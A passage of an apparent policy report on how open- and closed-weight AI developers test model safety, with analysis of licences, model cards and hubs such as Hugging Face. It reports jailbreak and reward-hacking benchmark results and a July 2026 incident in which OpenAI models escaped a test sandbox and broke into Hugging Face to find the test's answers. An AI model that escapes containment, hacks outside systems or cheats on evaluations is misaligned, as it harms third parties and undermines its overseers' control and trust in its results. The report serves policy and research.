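The 3.6% figure is a poor guide to how many important models go untested, because the sample includes 116 research models and goes back to before ChatGPT. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, who also release many small models, and it warned against ranking companies by their percentages because they name and divide their versions differently. It also found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for hacking, biological risk and loss of control, a finding that depends less on how models are counted. The evaluation of V4 Pro that DeepSeek commissioned came out in November, too late to be included.

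Chinese developers run tests that the public never sees. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI regulation, says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies must run a battery of tests and submit the results. Most of this work concerns political and social content. In July 2025, the Chinese research institute CAICT released evaluations of 15 models from three companies. It found serious risks but left most of the results anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

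These duties probably explain part of the pattern. A Chinese company can spend many hours on compulsory tests and have nothing to publish about biological weapons, while a California law quoted by METR requires large developers to publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risks. However, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) credits China's rules on content labels and incident reports with giving Chinese firms stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. The 2026 edition attributes the ratings of all three Chinese companies largely to regulation rather than to their own leadership on safety.

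### GLM-5.2 on its developer's own service

The safety nonprofit SaferAI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in August 2026 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, as The Next Web reports. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark with it.

Open weights do not seem to explain this result, because SaferAI used Z.ai's own hosted service, and nobody had downloaded the model or removed a safeguard. Z.ai could have published the weights and still trained GLM-5.2 to refuse these requests or put a filter in front of it. The model was capable enough to need safeguards, since CAISI (2026) found its hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

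Openness could still have had an indirect effect. A developer may see little point in filtering its own service when an attacker can download the weights and avoid the filter. But the guardrails on DeepSeek's V4 Pro show that an open developer can make its service safer if it wants to. Z.ai may also have had a commercial reason to let its model help with attacks. Security researchers need such help to defend against attacks, and a model that always refuses, as Opus 4.7 nearly did, is useless to them. Zero refusals on such tasks is a bad result if the user is a criminal, but much less clearly bad if the user is testing their own network.

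### Differences among closed models

In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI found that leading closed models differ substantially in how well they resist attack, according to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). This suggests that keeping weights private does not by itself lead to strong safeguards. FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran them against four closed models. It counted universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a whole area, such as biological weapons.

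| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Above $14,200 |

All four models come from wealthy American companies, and Google is richer than Anthropic. Nationality, wealth and openness can't easily explain such a gap, so the developers' own priorities probably matter a lot. FAR.AI used only a basic set of attacks, and better ones might have broken the other two models too.

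Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* also shows large differences among closed models. Gray Swan says its researchers write the benchmarks, run new releases on them, and keep the questions private to keep them out of training data. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task, across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst, but two closed models, Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), cheated more. Google's later Gemini 4 Neon, also closed, cheated in 8%.

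The tracker had 78 model reports in early December, but Gray Swan had tested 54 models for safeguards against chemical misuse and only 20 for reward hacking. Gray Swan has developed other safety tests with Nvidia, whose models it grades, though it says it pays for the public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. The tracker measures how models behave, so it cannot show whether a developer failed to test a model or tested it and released it anyway.

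Openness seems to matter most in biology. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* found open and closed models broadly similar in safety, except that open models had notably lower safety scores on biological risk. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found the strongest biological guardrails in a few very capable closed models. Scores also changed from day to day, which SecureBio takes as evidence that providers were adjusting the safeguards around their models. Such adjustments do not reach downloaded copies, so strong biological safeguards are easier to maintain on closed models. But most closed developers have not matched the safeguards on those few models.

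Companies that sell products built on closed models can disclose very little about safety testing. Staufer and other researchers examined 30 AI agents available by December 2025, many built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026) reports that 25 came with no internal safety results and 23 with no information on outside testing.

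### Differences among open models

Chinese open-weight models vary about as widely as closed ones. In late 2025 the testing company Holistic AI measured how well several models resisted jailbreaks. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* reports that MiniMax M2 and Claude resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek resisted 87% and Moonshot's Kimi K2 resisted 42%. Two of Alibaba's open models scored 84% and 32%. Holistic AI sells testing services, and its results cover only attacks made through prompts. But scores ranged from 32% to 100% among models that were all Chinese and open-weight.

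This range makes it hard to generalise about Chinese developers. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* quotes a Stanford analysis that found "some evidence" that Chinese developers may focus less on safety than American ones. The analysis also cites CAISI's tests of DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's results are weak evidence about MiniMax.

A company's safety testing can also change while its models stay open. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 with a system card that mentioned no safety tests, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* notes, though the company may have run some privately. Less than a year later, it commissioned Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, but this was only a partial improvement because the scores measure ability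 and not safeguards. Z.ai also let selected security partners examine the model before it published the weights. It gave the model's skill at finding and exploiting security flaws as its reason for the delay, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. At least for Z.ai, then, the model's abilities affected how much testing it did before release.

### Open and closed models from one developer

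The best way to isolate the effect of openness would be to compare open and closed models of similar ability from the same developer. Country, funding, law and company culture would be nearly the same for both. If the developer tested the open model less, openness would be the likely cause.

In the best-documented case, openness gave OpenAI a reason to run an extra test, the worst-case training of gpt-oss. But OpenAI is rich and has an established safety team, and a smaller developer with the same reason to test might not run any extra tests.

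Alibaba could provide a Chinese comparison. It kept Qwen 3.7 closed and announced in July 2026 that Qwen 3.8 would be open, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's newsletter *AI Under Heaven—01*. If Alibaba published fuller safety results for the closed generation, that would be evidence that openness contributes to weaker safety testing. But Alibaba received an F for risk assessment when its best models were closed, which suggests that the difference would be small. Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+ between the 2025 and 2026 editions of the index, while it was moving from open to closed models. But the institute behind the index credits Meta with a more detailed safety framework, which Meta could have written while keeping its models open.

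SemiAnalysis has the data for a much larger comparison, since it recorded the release date, licence and weight availability of all 857 models. Splitting its 31 positive results by company and by whether the weights were public would show whether Chinese developers disclose less about their open models than about their closed ones, although 31 results are too few to detect anything but a large difference.

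Even then, developers choose which models to publish, and often publish the weaker ones, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. A developer might reasonably test a weak open model less than a strong closed one, and a simple count would make this look like an effect of openness. For now, the large differences in testing among closed models and among open ones suggest that the developer matters, and no existing comparison provides equally good evidence that openness does.

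## Licences and model cards

A developer that publishes model weights can attach documents to them. If one of those documents could require everyone who takes the model to test it, or at least to pass on the developer's own test results, differences in how careful developers are would matter less.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes model cards from acceptable use policies, which list the uses that the developer forbids, and from licences, which give people permission to copy and change the model, sometimes on conditions. A use policy generally has legal force only if the licence includes it.

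### Four kinds of terms

Most popular open-weight models have a permissive licence. In January 2026, 61.4% of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face had one, according to Chae and colleagues. Such a licence mainly requires anyone who passes the model on to keep the notices.

Some developers write their own community licence instead. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 allows broad use but sets rules on naming and marketing, and very large platforms need separate permission. Responsible AI Licences allow any use of a model except a list of harms, such as surveillance and disinformation (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, 2026). The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion both came out under licences of this kind. Closed providers have terms of service, which apply to a customer's account rather than to a copy of the model.

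| Document | Who agrees | Who can detect a breach | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | Nobody has to click anything | Anyone who inspects a published copy | A copyright claim, if copyright covers weights |
| Community licence | Whoever clicks to accept it at the official download | The developer, if the use is public | Loss of the licence, or a takedown request |
| Responsible AI Licence | Whoever accepts it, though copies may omit it | The developer, if the use is public | Limits on further use, though nobody has tested this in court |
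| Closed provider's terms | Every account holder | The provider, by monitoring accounts | Suspension of the account |

A user who downloads Llama from its official repository must click to accept Meta's licence, and American courts generally enforce agreements accepted this way. But *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) cites a large study in which only 0.2% of internet users opened the linked terms. A downstream developer could easily take on a duty to test without knowing it.

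Newman and Sawicki examined 86 generative AI tools. All of them came with terms, most of which the provider could change at any time. A closed provider could therefore impose a testing duty on all its customers at once. A developer that has released a model under Apache 2.0 cannot add such a duty to that release, because the permission is irrevocable.

The remedies differ even more. A closed provider can suspend a customer without going to court, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has to find the offender and then sue. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, knew of no developer that had sued anyone for breaking responsible-use terms, even though some violations were obvious. For example, people used image generators such as Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of others without their consent, which the terms prohibited.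 The San Francisco City Attorney sued website owners who had misused open models in this way, but the models' developers did not sue. In 2023 Meta sent takedown requests to sites with unofficial copies of Llama, then gave up as the model spread and recipients contested the requests.

Cost probably doesn't explain this reluctance, since some of these developers are among the richest companies in the world. Henderson and Lemley think the legal case is weak. Developers that want people to adopt their models may also have little commercial reason to sue users.

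Closed providers do not always enforce their terms. Henderson and Lemley found that models would give medical, financial and legal advice even where the provider's terms prohibited it. Still, a provider that decides to enforce a term can do so the same day.

### Why a licence may not bind

The Open Source Definition does not allow licences to restrict fields of use, so a licence with a list of forbidden uses does not count as open-source. One software developer told Stinckwich and colleagues that this rule lets people use a work without consulting its owner. Even a term as mild as "Don't break the law" would leave users asking the owner which law it meant.

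Open-source licences cannot restrict what people use a work for, which is less of an obstacle to a safety record than to a use policy. Apache 2.0 already requires people who redistribute a work to keep certain notices. A condition that they also keep a file of test results would not restrict use, so it might be compatible with an open-source licence.

Copyright is a more serious difficulty. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a programmer sued over code used in someone else's commercial software in breach of its open-source licence. The district court thought the licence too broad for this to be copyright infringement. Creative Commons' *Jacobsen v Katzer* explains that the Federal Circuit disagreed on appeal, holding that the licence's restrictions were conditions of the permission to copy, so breaking them was infringement. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2008),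 the appeal court noted that enforcing such conditions helps ensure that a licence stays with the work as it is passed on. A person can infringe copyright without having agreed to anything, so an open-source licence can be enforced against someone who got the code third-hand.

Henderson and Lemley doubt that copyright protects model weights, because American copyright requires a human author. People choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the weights. The US Copyright Office has compared writing a prompt to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning could apply to training a model. They add that weights are probably functional, like a procedure, and copyright does not cover procedures. Copyright probably does cover the software that runs the weights, but users can easily switch to other software. Chae and colleagues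 agree that weights are unlikely to qualify but note that there is no settled precedent.

Even if copyright covers weights, a testing duty might not be a condition of the kind in *Jacobsen*. American courts distinguish conditions, which limit the permission to copy, from promises that accompany it. A developer can enforce a promise only as a contract, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it.

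Whether terms are enforceable can depend on whether the user agreed to them. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), the Ninth Circuit refused to enforce a website's "browsewrap" terms, which a visitor supposedly accepts just by using the site, because the site had not given enough notice of them, as Proskauer's *Browsewrap Agreement Held Unenforceable Against Consumer Due to Insufficient Notice* (2014) reports. If a user did not actually know of the terms, the court asks whether the site's content and design would have alerted a "reasonably prudent user", according to Willamette Law Online's *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble, Inc* (2014). Henderson and Lemley point out that people often re-upload open-weight models with the licence changed or missing. Even a prudent user of such a copy would not know what the original developer wanted.

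Even when both sides have agreed to a contract, federal copyright law overrides some claims under it that would give a company copyright-like control over material that copyright leaves free. Courts disagree about how far this goes. The Seventh Circuit has usually let such contracts stand, while the Second Circuit has been more willing to reject them. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training competing models to be the most likely to fail and think that a few narrow responsible-use terms may survive. A duty to test for dangerous abilities restricts neither copying nor competition, so it would probably hold up better in court than most terms.

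A legislature can avoid some of these doubts by putting the duty into law. Under California's AI Transparency Act, certain developers must require their licensees to keep a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A developer that learns of a breach has 96 hours to revoke the licence, and the licensee then has a legal duty to stop using the system. That duty would not depend on whether copyright covers the weights. But the developer would first have to learn of the breach, and revoking a licence does not delete anyone's copy.

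### Qwen's licence and usage policy

Alibaba has released most of its open Qwen models under Apache 2.0. It also has a usage policy on its website that prohibits harmful, illegal and deceptive uses, among others. Apache 2.0 places no conditions on what people use the model for, so someone could follow the licence and still break the policy. Chae and colleagues think the licence often overrides the policy when the two conflict.

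Alibaba would also struggle to show that downloaders knew about the policy, since neither the licence nor the model cards mention it. Barnes & Noble's terms were at least on the site where Nguyen was shopping, but someone who downloads Qwen from Hugging Face may never visit Alibaba's site. The policy's penalties, which include warnings and removal, seem better suited to customers of Alibaba's own service than to people who run the model themselves.

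This affects many popular models. Qwen accounted for 19.2% of the 500 that Chae and colleagues studied. Alibaba could avoid the conflict by writing the policy into the licence, as Meta does for Llama. It has already restricted the licence of its flagship Qwen 3.8-Max for commercial reasons. But a Qwen licence with use restrictions would no longer be open source, which might put off some developers who build on the model.

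### What the cards contain

Model cards could be useful even if nobody can enforce a licence, because a careful downstream developer needs to know what tests the original developer ran. Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 most downloaded models.

| What they looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific fields | 376 | 75.2% |
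| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The 21.2% excludes Qwen because its model cards do not mention the usage policy. Including Qwen would raise the share to about 40%, but downloaders had no reason to know about most of the added policies.

The 75.2% figure is weak evidence of testing. Chae and colleagues searched the cards for words related to the risks in a list by the US standards institute NIST, and the figure appears to be the share of cards that contained at least one. A card that only warned of "bias" would count even if nobody had tested for it. Some words are also very general. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and weapons of mass destruction, but a developer could use it to advertise a model's skill at mathematics. These two categories had the most matches, with 288 and 256 models, so far fewer cards may discuss hacking or weapons. Chae and colleagues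 also complain that safety sections often give general warnings without explaining the test method, the failures found or the conditions under which safeguards weaken.

More popular models did not have better documentation. The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many safety words a card contained. The developer mattered much more: Meta's and Google's cards tended to contain many of these words, while Qwen's tended to contain few. All 500 models were popular, so the result cannot show whether popular models have better cards than obscure ones. But among widely used models, thin documentation does not seem to deter many users, so developers have little reason to expect a fuller card to attract more of them.

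### The proposed safety card

Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card for every open-weight model. Its heritage section records the base model, any merging with other models, and any other AI system that produced the model's training data or judged its answers. Without this information, a downstream developer cannot tell whether a model learned to refuse harmful requests through human feedback or by imitating another company's model.

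Another section records how the model responded when testers made a harmful request directly, reworded it, presented it as fiction, built up to it over several turns, or used a jailbreak. The developer also gives the number of test questions, the test date, and whether a person or another model judged the answers. The section has space for the developer to report how much effort it took to remove the safeguards and which method worked best, which would make tampering tests easier to compare.

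The card also warns people who modify the model that the reported results apply only to the release the developer tested. It tells them to replace or update the card and repeat the safety tests after any significant change.

The proposal would make test results much easier to find, but it is not a shared safety standard. Each developer would still choose its own questions, and Chae and colleagues make standard safety benchmarks optional because they consider a model's heritage more important. Two cards could report the same 95% refusal rate from tests of very different difficulty. The card also has no pass mark, and developers would fill it in themselves. Chae and colleagues accept that developers may disclose selectively, and suggest outside audits and checks by hosting platforms.

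The card covers only open-weight models, on the grounds that closed providers can enforce their rules by technical means. Open and closed models would then have separate paperwork, although they could share most of it. A closed model can also have learned from another company's model, and jailbreak test results are just as useful to its customers.

To give the card legal support, Chae and colleagues have drafted a revision of Apache 2.0. It includes Meta's use policy for Llama 4 and lets the developer end the licence if someone seriously breaks it. People who publish a modified model must state in its card that they changed it, and must keep the attribution notices from the original card. The draft does not require them to keep the original test results or run new tests. It also relies on the developer's "intellectual property or other rights" in the weights, so it would not settle whether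 such rights exist.

### How documents get lost

Even a good safety card is useful only to people who receive it. The best evidence on whether documents are passed on with a model concerns licence notices. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) traced 124,278 supply chains, each running from a training dataset to a model on Hugging Face to an application on GitHub. It focused on chains in which every part was labelled with one of three permissive licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause).

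Those chains contained 4,077 models. The licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include the full licence text, but 95.8% of the models lacked it, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Across the 15 verified organisations with the most followers, only seven of 462 datasets and models had both.

Jewitt and colleagues then looked for the copyright notices of the few models with complete documents in the applications that used them. They found the notice in 121 of 2,104 cases (5.75%). Of the 58 models trained on properly documented datasets, 16 kept the dataset's notice.

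If developers lose copyright notices, safety cards may disappear in the same way, or faster. A notice is a line or two that a developer can copy unchanged, and programmers have known for decades that they should keep it. A safety card runs to several pages and needs new work whenever the model changes, and usually no licence requires anyone to keep it.

But the study measured only notices, and safety records could be kept at a different rate. Developers may ignore a notice because it seems like a formality, yet keep a test result that a customer has asked to see. The 5.75% figure also describes the step from a model to an application, and many applications download the model from Hugging Face by name when they run. Their developers may not be redistributing the model at all, and anyone who reads the code can follow the name back to the original card. Jewitt and colleagues counted a notice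 as kept only if its exact wording appeared, ignoring punctuation and capitals, so a link or a reworded credit did not count.

Tracing a model back to the one it was derived from is harder. Only 29.6% of the models on Hugging Face have a listed base model. Developers trained some of the others from scratch, but for many derivatives the reader has no way to find the base model's card.

The high rate of loss is not inevitable. In the permissively labelled chains, 91.9% of the GitHub applications had the full licence text, compared with 4.2% of the models. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that much of the difference comes from the design of the two sites, because GitHub users expect to find a licence file beside the code, whereas Hugging Face users choose a licence label for the model card. If so, people would probably keep safety records more often on a hub that required them.

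### One model and two derivatives

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model called Heron. Users click to accept its community licence, which includes a use policy. Heron's safety card reports that it refused 97% of direct requests for dangerous help. The card also reports that, in a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, Heron stayed below a danger threshold after a month of training in hacking.

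A health software company trains Heron further on medical text and publishes it as Heron Clinic. The company names Heron as the base model and copies the licence and safety card to the new page, but runs no new safety tests and does not ask users to click to accept the licence. A hobbyist then merges Heron Clinic with another model, compresses the result to run on a laptop, and uploads it as Kestrel Mini. The hobbyist names no base model, chooses the Apache 2.0 label out of habit, and writes a two-line description of the model's speed.

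| | Heron | Heron Clinic | Kestrel Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use policy | Probably binds anyone who clicked | May bind users who saw it | Missing |
| 97% refusal rate | Valid for this version | On the card, but possibly wrong | Missing |
| Worst-case hacking test | A fair estimate at release | Probably still useful | Missing, and less reliable after the merge |

If copyright covers the weights, the hobbyist had no right to offer them under Apache 2.0, and Heron's developer could sue people who had never heard of Heron. If it does not, someone who downloads Kestrel Mini has probably not agreed to any of the developer's terms. In either case, the developer cannot see what people do with the model on their own laptops.

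The refusal rate is the easiest result to misuse. Even harmless further training can weaken refusals, as Tse and colleagues noted, so Heron Clinic may refuse far fewer than 97% of dangerous requests while its copied card still gives that figure. A hospital that relied on the card would be worse informed than one that found no figure and ran its own test.

The worst-case test remains more informative because Heron's developer had already examined what further training could do. Ordinary medical training is unlikely to make Heron better at hacking than a month of deliberate effort did, so the result should still give a rough upper limit on Heron Clinic's hacking ability. It is less informative about Kestrel Mini, because the other model in the merge may have added abilities that Heron never had. A worst-case estimate is probably the most useful result on an original developer's card for people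 further down the chain, but few developers have published one.

Nobody in this example had a duty to test Heron Clinic. The health company that developed it was best placed to do so, because it knew what it had changed, had customers who might ask for results, and was easy to identify if it refused. Heron's licence could have required the company to repeat the refusal test before publishing. The company might well have complied, since it had clicked to accept the terms and copied them faithfully. The same clause would hardly have affected the hobbyist, who would be easier to reach through the hub that hosted Kestrel Mini or through a law on modified models.

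## Model hubs

Heron's developer had no contract with the hobbyist who made Kestrel Mini, but the hobbyist still needed a site to host the file. Most people who publish a model use one of a few hubs. The largest is Hugging Face, an American company whose site held just over three million models in September 2026. Its rules apply to everyone who uploads there, including people who never agreed to a developer's licence.

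### What a hub does

A hub stores a model's files, gives the model a page and lets people download it. Hugging Face keeps each model in a version-controlled folder, according to its *Hub documentation*, so visitors can see what changed and when. The uploader can label the model with its task, licence, base model and training data, and other people can search by these labels. The model's page shows the model card, any test results and the number of downloads.

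A developer can gate a model so that users must request access before downloading it. This is the closest thing a hub has to a closed provider's account checks, but it discourages users. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Meet Users*, sampled 331 discussion threads about 21 general language models on Hugging Face. Access and licensing made up 28% of the topics raised, more than any other subject, and the Llama models caused particular trouble. A developer that wants many users therefore has a reason not to gate its models.

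Hugging Face also works with the security company Protect AI, which scans models for malicious code. Users can see the results before they download a model, according to eSafety's *Hugging Face*. These scans protect the downloader's computer, but they cannot show whether the model would help someone attack other computers or make a weapon.

Anyone can report a published model to Hugging Face's moderators. According to the company's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3*, if the community flags a model as high-risk, the company can make it less prominent, ask the owner to gate it or make it private, or disable access. These measures can slow a model's spread but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

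A company that sets rules for publication, hears complaints and punishes offenders does much of a regulator's work. In a 2023 paper, described in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*, Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale compared how several hubs do this. Models are harder to moderate than photographs or posts because a model can both contain illegal material and be used for purposes the uploader never considered. Moderators have to guess at those uses, often from a two-line description.

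### Rules for uploading

Hugging Face requires little of people before they upload. According to ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, the content policy in force in August 2026 requires users to take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their content could help someone generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. The company can remove content and suspend accounts. ConductAtlas notes that it can also act case by case against models outside the listed categories. The duties that ConductAtlas highlights do not include testing a model for dangerous abilities such as hacking.

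The duty on exploitation material came from Australian law. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, warned Hugging Face that Australians had downloaded models from the site and used them to make such material, including images of real children. Hugging Face then changed its terms for all account holders. If the company learns of a breach and fails to act, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million.

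So a regulator in one fairly small market changed the terms for uploaders everywhere by putting pressure on a single hub. But the clause is vague because it does not specify a test or any evidence that the uploader must supply. Australia does not require much more of hubs. eSafety (2026) lists duties to enforce policies, respond to user reports and deter people from sharing prohibited material. eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), which covers material such as online pornography, exempts hubs from the risk assessment that it requires of some other services.

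ModelScope, the best-known Chinese hub, is similar to Hugging Face but belongs to Alibaba. According to 404 Media, Hugging Face confirmed in 2023 that the Chinese government had blocked its site. The two hubs therefore serve partly separate groups of users, and they operate under different laws. Chinese developers publish on Hugging Face to reach foreign users, so a testing rule there would give them a reason to test their models, but they could still publish untested models on ModelScope.

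Civitai is a smaller hub for image generators and for add-ons that teach a generator a particular style or face. It has banned models of real people since 2025, a stricter rule than Hugging Face's.

### The state of the records

To require safety tests, a hub would first need to know what each model is and what it came from. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, mapped all 1.82 million public models on Hugging Face in June 2025. They then checked the records of 378 text-generation models from the most downloaded tenth of that category. In 96% of the sample, at least one of five important fields was missing or wrong.

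| Field | Share of models missing it |
|---|---|
| Performance results | 83% |
| Training data, where relevant | 77% |
| Prompt template (the input format the model expects), where relevant | 34% |
| Base model, where there is one | 31% |
| Licence | 28% |

The 96% figure covers only popular text models, not all 1.82 million models. Records for obscure models may well be worse. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 7.1% of all models on the site named their training data. The 96% figure also does not show how many models went untested, because none of the five fields covers safety.

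The base model matters most for a safety rule, because users can learn from it whose test results might still apply. When uploaders named one, they were right 97% of the time. The main problem is that many leave the field blank, which the hub could fix by making the field compulsory. Chen and colleagues want Hugging Face to enforce stricter requirements of this kind. But accuracy might fall, because some people who now leave the field blank would probably enter something false.

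Chen and colleagues also tested popular models before and after modification. One test used prompt injection, the hidden-instruction attack in Gray Swan's tracker. Retraining all of a model's weights on labelled examples raised the attack's success rate by a median of 22 percentage points across 19 pairs of models. Training only a small set of weights left the rate almost unchanged in most cases. Merged models tended to behave like their safest or riskiest parent, and seldom like the average of the two. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a hub could use records of how each derivative was made to decide which ones most need retesting.

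These records so far show little sign of legal duties. The European Union has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports a search of Hugging Face a month later. Of more than four million cards for models, datasets and apps, 1,394 mentioned the EU's AI Act, as did 41 discussion threads and 132 descriptions of file changes.

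Most of the cards that mentioned the Act stated briefly that the model complied or that users were responsible for complying, but few explained how. In the discussions, users alleged 15 violations, but one person made ten of the allegations, and other users reported that person as spam in three of the threads. The owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, however, said they had retired both models partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements.

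These low numbers suggest that uploaders won't fill in legal records on a hub just because a law exists, but they do not show that developers are breaking the law. Many models on the site are too narrow to count as general-purpose, and developers of open-source models without systemic risk have fewer duties. A developer can also comply without naming the Act, or publish its documents elsewhere. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues want hubs to check automatically whether a model needs legal records and to offer a template.

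Their data also provide slight evidence that requiring cards works. Hugging Face hosts small apps, called Spaces, which cannot run without a card that holds their settings. Cards accompany 99.5% of the apps, compared with 66.4% of the models, for which they are optional. An app's card may contain only settings, so this is evidence that people will supply a required file, but not that they will write a good one.

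### Civitai's ban

In May 2025 Civitai announced that it would ban models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that payment processors had pressed for the change because they did not want to be associated with nonconsensual pornography. Most of the banned models depicted female celebrities, and Civitai deleted at least 50,000.

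Users began to organise before the deletions started. They downloaded models, shared a program that could upload them in batches, and put copies on Hugging Face under names such as "LORA" and "Test model". Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find these copies, but the users built a separate website where a person could enter a model's old name, old address or hash (a code computed from a file's contents that identifies the file) and get a link to the copy.

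404 Media found more than 5,000 of the copies using data that two University of Zurich researchers, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had collected from Civitai. Hugging Face did not reply to its questions. The company's content policy forbids sexual content made without consent, but it did not explicitly forbid models of real people. Such models produce sexual images only if someone asks for them. Other models on the site violated the policy much more clearly. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens with file names that described pornographic images of female celebrities.

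The payment processors got Civitai to change its rules without any law or agreed standard, because Civitai needed to take payments. Large buyers or cloud companies might be able to push a hub towards safety testing in the same way. But the processors' pressure applied to one company, and another hub with a looser rule was available for free.

Still, the ban may have removed many of the models from public view, and it made the rest harder to find. The copies that 404 Media found amount to about a tenth of the number Civitai deleted, though there were probably more on Hugging Face and elsewhere. The added difficulty would deter curious visitors much more than determined ones. This is a poor result for the women depicted, because a single user with a hidden copy can still harm them.

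Hugging Face could also have found the copies, as a journalist did using a list of models and a public website. If Civitai had shared the hashes of the models it deleted, Hugging Face could have checked them against the hashes of its own files and automatically blocked exact matches. Altering a file slightly would defeat this check, but these users had a reason to keep the files unchanged because their index relied partly on the original hashes.

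### The July 2026 breach

Safety standards also depend on developers telling one another when something goes wrong. OpenAI and Hugging Face, which are on opposite sides of the open–closed divide, had to do this in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and had reduced some of their safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers.

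| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| About 20 July | The two companies begin official contact |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models did it |
| 25 July | Hugging Face's chief executive publicly asks for the details |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

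Hugging Face, the open platform, reported the incident before OpenAI did, although it knew less. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described how the attacker got in, what it reached and what the company had fixed. It reported no sign of tampering with the models that the public downloads. Hugging Face had also gone to the police because, as far as it knew, the attacker could have been a criminal. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI took roughly ten days to confirm its role.

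OpenAI may not have been able to call sooner. It says its security team discovered the activity internally, but ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not know about the break-in until Hugging Face published its post. Both could be true if the internal discovery came after the post. In its August report, OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Poor monitoring therefore probably explains more of the delay than secrecy.

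Once they were in contact, the companies cooperated fairly well despite the division between open and closed developers. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's own review and gave its staff access to models for defensive security work. It also arranged for two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved.

Outsiders were limited in what they could learn about the break-in. One of the models was unreleased, so other researchers could not run it to see whether it would do the same thing again. OpenAI also held most of the evidence about the test environment and the instructions the models had received. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI's and Hugging Face's first accounts differed materially and that OpenAI did not say how long the models had had access.

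OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the breach. The laws of California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident identically, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). Three of the four categories require actual harm, such as injury or a billion dollars in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena are unsure whether the breach meets every part of that definition. They argue that developers should have to report surprising capabilities and security failures even if nobody was hurt. The Trump administration's new framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents that models cause before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

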